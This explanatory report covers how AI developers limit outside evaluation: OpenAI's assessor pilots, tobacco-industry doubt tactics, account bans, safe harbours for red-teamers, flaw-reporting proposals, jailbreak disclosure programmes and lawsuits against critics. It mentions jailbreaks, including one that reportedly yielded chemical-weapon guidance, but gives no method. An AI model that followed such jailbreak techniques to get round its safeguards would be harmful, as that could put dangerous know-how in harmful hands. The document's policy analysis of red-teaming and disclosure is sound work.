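These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk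 to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the subjects they will study, but concluded that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI tied the pilots to the less demanding White House accord and didn't mention the September promise, so the company can measure itself against the easier of the two.

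The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. The Hugging Face breach involved an internal model, so the public could never learn about the kind of behaviour that prompted the promises. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limits on interviews are also serious, because an employee is often the only person who can tell an outsider which records to ask for. Redactions do less damage if the assessor can explain how they affected the conclusions, and both Apollo and Transluce have secured that right.

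By December 2026, Anthropic had carried out the central part of its promise by placing METR's team inside the company, while OpenAI had begun a narrower version. Transluce's pilot will run into January and Apollo's until at least March. Hiring an external auditor by the accord's 31 December deadline won't determine how much that auditor may see. Transluce plans to publish which of its access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

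## How companies dispute, restrict and fund outside evidence

Companies refuse assessors' requests, dispute findings, close testers' accounts, sue critics and fund research themselves, all of which can weaken outside evidence. Sometimes they are right to resist, because outsiders make mistakes and some people who probe a chatbot for weapons recipes are actually trying to obtain them.

### The cigarette makers' research programme

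In 1950, American and British researchers found that patients with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked heavily than other patients. In December 1953 another team reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York that month and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They disputed that anyone had proved the link and promised to pay for research into it.

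Some of their objections were reasonable at the time. The 1950 studies compared people who were already ill with people who weren't, so something else might have caused both the smoking and the illness. Ronald Fisher, a statistician the industry was paying as a consultant, raised this possibility. Mouse skin is also a poor substitute for a human lung. But from 1954, a British study that followed some 40,000 doctors found the same link in people who had been healthy at the start, and the companies kept saying the question was open.

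Tobacco companies' internal documents, which became public mainly through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, show that they knew of the link between smoking and lung cancer while publicly disputing it. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and found that clinical data tended to confirm the link. Scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product."

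Tobacco companies spent roughly $300 million over four decades through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Scientific advisers chose most of the grants, and many went to sound work on genetics, viruses and the general biology of cancer. Even honest studies could help the industry by drawing attention to causes other than smoking and letting spokesmen say that research was continuing. Lawyers picked a further set of "special projects", partly to supply witnesses for lawsuits.

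Such a programme can be a good investment. Suppose a company earns $300 million a year from a product it would have to withdraw if a finding were settled, and spends $10 million a year keeping the finding unsettled. The programme pays for itself if each year of spending delays the withdrawal by about 12 days or more.

Nobody can say exactly how many years the research programme delayed change, because addiction and advertising also kept people smoking. Philip Morris publicly acknowledged the medical consensus on lung cancer in 1999, 45 years after the "Frank Statement". Public opinion changed sooner. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about 41% in 1954 to about 70% in 1969, and cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, just before the Surgeon General's report confirmed the danger. The doubt helped the companies most in court,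 where they defeated or wore down nearly every smoker who sued them until the 1990s. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close the Council.

### Telling criticism from delay

An AI company that attacks a study may be behaving like the cigarette makers, or it may have found a mistake. What the company does after objecting usually helps to show which.

| Question | Sign of honest criticism | Sign of delay |
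|---|---|---|
| What result would change the company's mind? | The company specifies one in advance | More research is always needed |
| Does it hold data that would settle the point? | It releases the data or lets a neutral party see them | It cites the data but keeps them secret |
| Does it judge favourable studies by the same standard? | It admits the same flaw in its own tests | It objects only to bad results |
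| What happens once critics answer the objection? | The company accepts the finding or drops the point | A new objection replaces the old one |
| Does it fix what nobody disputes? | Yes, while the argument continues | Everything waits for the argument to end |

The question about data is the most useful one to ask about AI, because developers hold usage records that outsiders lack. OpenAI objected that Common Sense Media had tested parental alerts before they were active, a claim that account records could confirm or refute. Tom Siegel, who runs the testing institute, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped OpenAI would share its data with outside researchers.

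A company can have a good reason to withhold conversations, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a researcher to read. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold totals, such as how many alerts the system sent last month. Testers should meet the same standard of openness, so a campaign group can't fairly complain about a company's unpublished logs if it won't publish its own prompts.

### Account bans and computer-misuse law

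In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain how the rules that companies write against misuse also stop outsiders from testing their products. To find out whether a chatbot will give instructions for self-harm, a researcher has to ask for them, but the terms of service usually forbid this. The company may then close the researcher's account without explanation, which can end their other projects if those depend on the same product.

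Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing films and artwork. The company repeatedly suspended him without refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money". A tester who wants to show that the generator copies films has to make it produce a copy, so a threat that is fair against people who sell pirated pictures could also apply to testers.

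American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

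The legal danger is probably smaller than many researchers fear. A federal court in Washington held in 2020 that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a crime under the computer-fraud law merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly the following year. Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to study bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, partly because it thought their problems came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change.

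Nobody can count the tests that people decided not to run because of company rules. Longpre and colleagues based their account of this deterrent on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they note leaves out anyone the rules had already put off. They also note that most of this research concerned OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and Meta's Llama, which testers could run on their own computers without risking a ban. This is another selection effect: a developer that makes testing difficult may look safer than one that allows it, simply because fewer people have found its flaws.

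The companies' best defence for suspending researchers' accounts is that they can't tell a researcher from a criminal by reading the prompts. A developer that notices someone trying fifty ways to get a nerve-agent recipe should suspend the account before investigating. This uncertainty justifies a quick suspension, but not a permanent one with no appeal.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its published rules on disclosure. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-fraud law and waive the terms of service that forbid it. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to penalise these testers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account suspended by mistake.

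In return, researchers would have to leave other users' data alone, report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company could still act against anyone who broke these rules. Universities or non-profits, rather than the companies, could vet researchers and take responsibility for those they approved.

The most important condition of a safe harbour is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved the sole right to judge a researcher's motives. Either company could therefore withdraw protection from a tester whose results embarrassed it.

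A company's promise can't protect anyone from prosecution, and it doesn't bind other companies. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice. Only lawmakers or prosecutors could protect someone who tests whether an image tool produces illegal pictures.

After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", which matched part of the request. Longpre and colleagues attribute the change to their draft, though they still found the wording ambiguous. Other companies were slower. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), published eleven months later, found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

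### One report for every affected company

Even a protected researcher has to know where to send a finding. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so telling one developer leaves the others exposed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a common system for reporting flaws, which 34 authors from universities, charities and companies including Google and Microsoft proposed in March 2025.

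Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and states which policy it breaks. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the form would also give the share of attempts that produced it, so that the company can't dismiss the result as a fluke. A central office would then send the form to every affected developer and distributor, set a deadline and eventually inform the public. Companies would pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

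In July 2026 some of the same researchers released a working demonstration of FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a report needs only six answers and can go to developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. Contacting a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. However, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through the system.

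Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety and abuse problems that aren't security flaws. HackerOne (2026), which runs such programmes for other companies, had published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop.

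Reports of *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, remain the hardest to file. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, described the options in August:

| Developer | Where outsiders can report a jailbreak | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Reward programme | Applicants need approval, and a confidentiality agreement covers even flaws already fixed |
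| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Claude Fable 5 | No payment, and researchers agree the date of publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Reward programme | Applicants need approval, and a confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No place to describe the method |
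| xAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Adam Gleave suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from answering, since a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue. That is plausible, but a shortage of staff to answer emails would explain the silence equally well. Both men have a stake in the argument, because Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for developers.

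Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous jailbreak still works, because criminals could copy it. It is much harder to defend after the company has fixed the flaw, or when it prevents a researcher from warning a rival whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that a less restrictive system is practical, since it requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other companies what they find. Its weapons programme kept its restrictions, although it covers a risk at least as serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the cyber programme came after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5, within days of its launch, over its cyber abilities.

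### X's lawsuit against its critics

Some companies have gone beyond closing accounts. In July 2023 Elon Musk's social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported that hate speech was spreading on the site. X accused the group of scraping posts in breach of the site's terms, and of using another organisation's login to access data held by a monitoring company. It claimed the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

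A social network has good reasons to restrict automated collection, which can expose users' personal data and overload its systems. But X did not sue for defamation, so it didn't have to prove that the reports were false. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The appeal judges also seemed unconvinced at a hearing on 30 September 2026, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

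A lawsuit can deter research even when it is weak. If a charity with an annual budget of $4 million has to spend $1 million defending itself, it loses a quarter of that year's work even if it wins. California reduces this danger by letting defendants recover their legal fees when a court throws out a suit aimed at their speech. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, but the group survived and went on to test ChatGPT and count images made by Grok. Media Matters, which X also sued that year, laid off about a dozen people in 2024 and partly blamed its legal costs.

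### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised it, using a lawsuit brought by Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, describes two subpoenas in August, one for the campaign group Encode and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven groups received subpoenas, and that the demands covered donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive.

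Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He added that sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena is standard practice.

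OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for part of what it did. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and a court may want to know whether a rival paid for it. Readers of a campaign group's report also deserve to know whether a rival funded it. But six of the seven groups played no part in the lawsuit. Calvin said that while he was campaigning for SB 53, California's AI safety law, OpenAI also asked for his private messages with the state's legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Few of those messages seem likely to concern Musk. Some of OpenAI's own employees publicly criticised the subpoenas.

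The groups OpenAI subpoenaed denied taking money from Musk. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53 from becoming law, but they may have harmed the smallest groups. The Midas Project, a watchdog then 19 months old, complained that insurers refused to cover it after reading about the dispute, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. No one has shown that OpenAI intended this, but a group without liability insurance has more reason to avoid naming a wealthy company.

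### American visa bans

Governments can restrict critics in ways that companies can't. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of trying to "coerce" American platforms into censoring opinions. TRT World's *'I won't be bullied away from my life's work'* lists them as former European commissioner Thierry Breton, two leaders of the German group HateAid, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed is a permanent US resident, so he risked detention and deportation. He sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from arresting him.

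The case hasn't settled whether the government may do this. On 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed it because a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. According to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026), she wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action". She left the order protecting him in place for now.

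A government can reasonably object when foreign officials regulate what its citizens read, and Breton had helped to write and enforce European rules for platforms. The objection is weaker against people who publish research and urge others to act on it. In December 2025 the administration also told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked on content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and some may now avoid subjects that could put their visas at risk. There is no public evidence that an AI developer asked for any of these measures.

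### Who pays the testers

Money can influence research without anyone falsifying a result. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviews' quality didn't explain the difference. Readers were misled whether the industry paid people who already agreed with it or its money changed their views.

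The Council for Tobacco Research influenced what researchers studied, which is harder to detect. If a funder supports only studies of chatbots' homework help, all of them can be accurate while nobody studies self-harm. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common such funding is, but not what the researchers would have studied without it.

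Refusing all industry money would also distort research, because testing is expensive and developers control much of the access researchers need. CNN reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tested ChatGPT for Teens, started with a budget of $20 million a year. Its funders include charitable foundations, financiers, Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it. The institute acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests. Common Sense Media says these funders have no control over what the institute publishes.

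Common Sense Media's ratings don't obviously favour the companies that fund it. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists earlier ratings of "moderate risk" for Anthropic's Claude, "high risk" for ChatGPT and for Google's Gemini for schools, and "unacceptable", the lowest rating, for Grok. ChatGPT for Teens later received the lowest rating too. Claude also did well when the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as violent teenagers, so its better rating may not be a favour to Anthropic.

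Funders may still influence which products an institute tests next, or how it behaves when a grant is due for renewal, even if it has issued a few harsh ratings. Insurers fund car crash tests, but AI testers don't yet have a similar natural sponsor. A compulsory fee on all large developers would come closest, since a company that disliked its rating couldn't stop paying. Until such a fee exists, an institute can reduce the pressure by publishing how much each funder gives and keeping any one company's share small enough that it could manage without it.

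### Moves between evaluators and developers

People who can test frontier models have skills that developers want, and they often move between developers and outside organisations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and the UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind. Former employees like these know where a company is likely to keep unfavourable results. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the transparency index and the safe-harbour proposal, moved in the other direction and joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had finalised the scores before he joined and that a colleague reviewed his work. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, so there is no sign of favouritism.

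Evidence from finance is mixed. A 2015 study found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because they wanted to demonstrate their skill. A 2016 study found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. AI evaluators are more like the analysts, because they judge a few companies that are also their most likely employers. A rule against joining a company within a year of grading it would reduce the temptation to favor it, but could make evaluators harder to recruit, since few other employers pay as well for the same skills.
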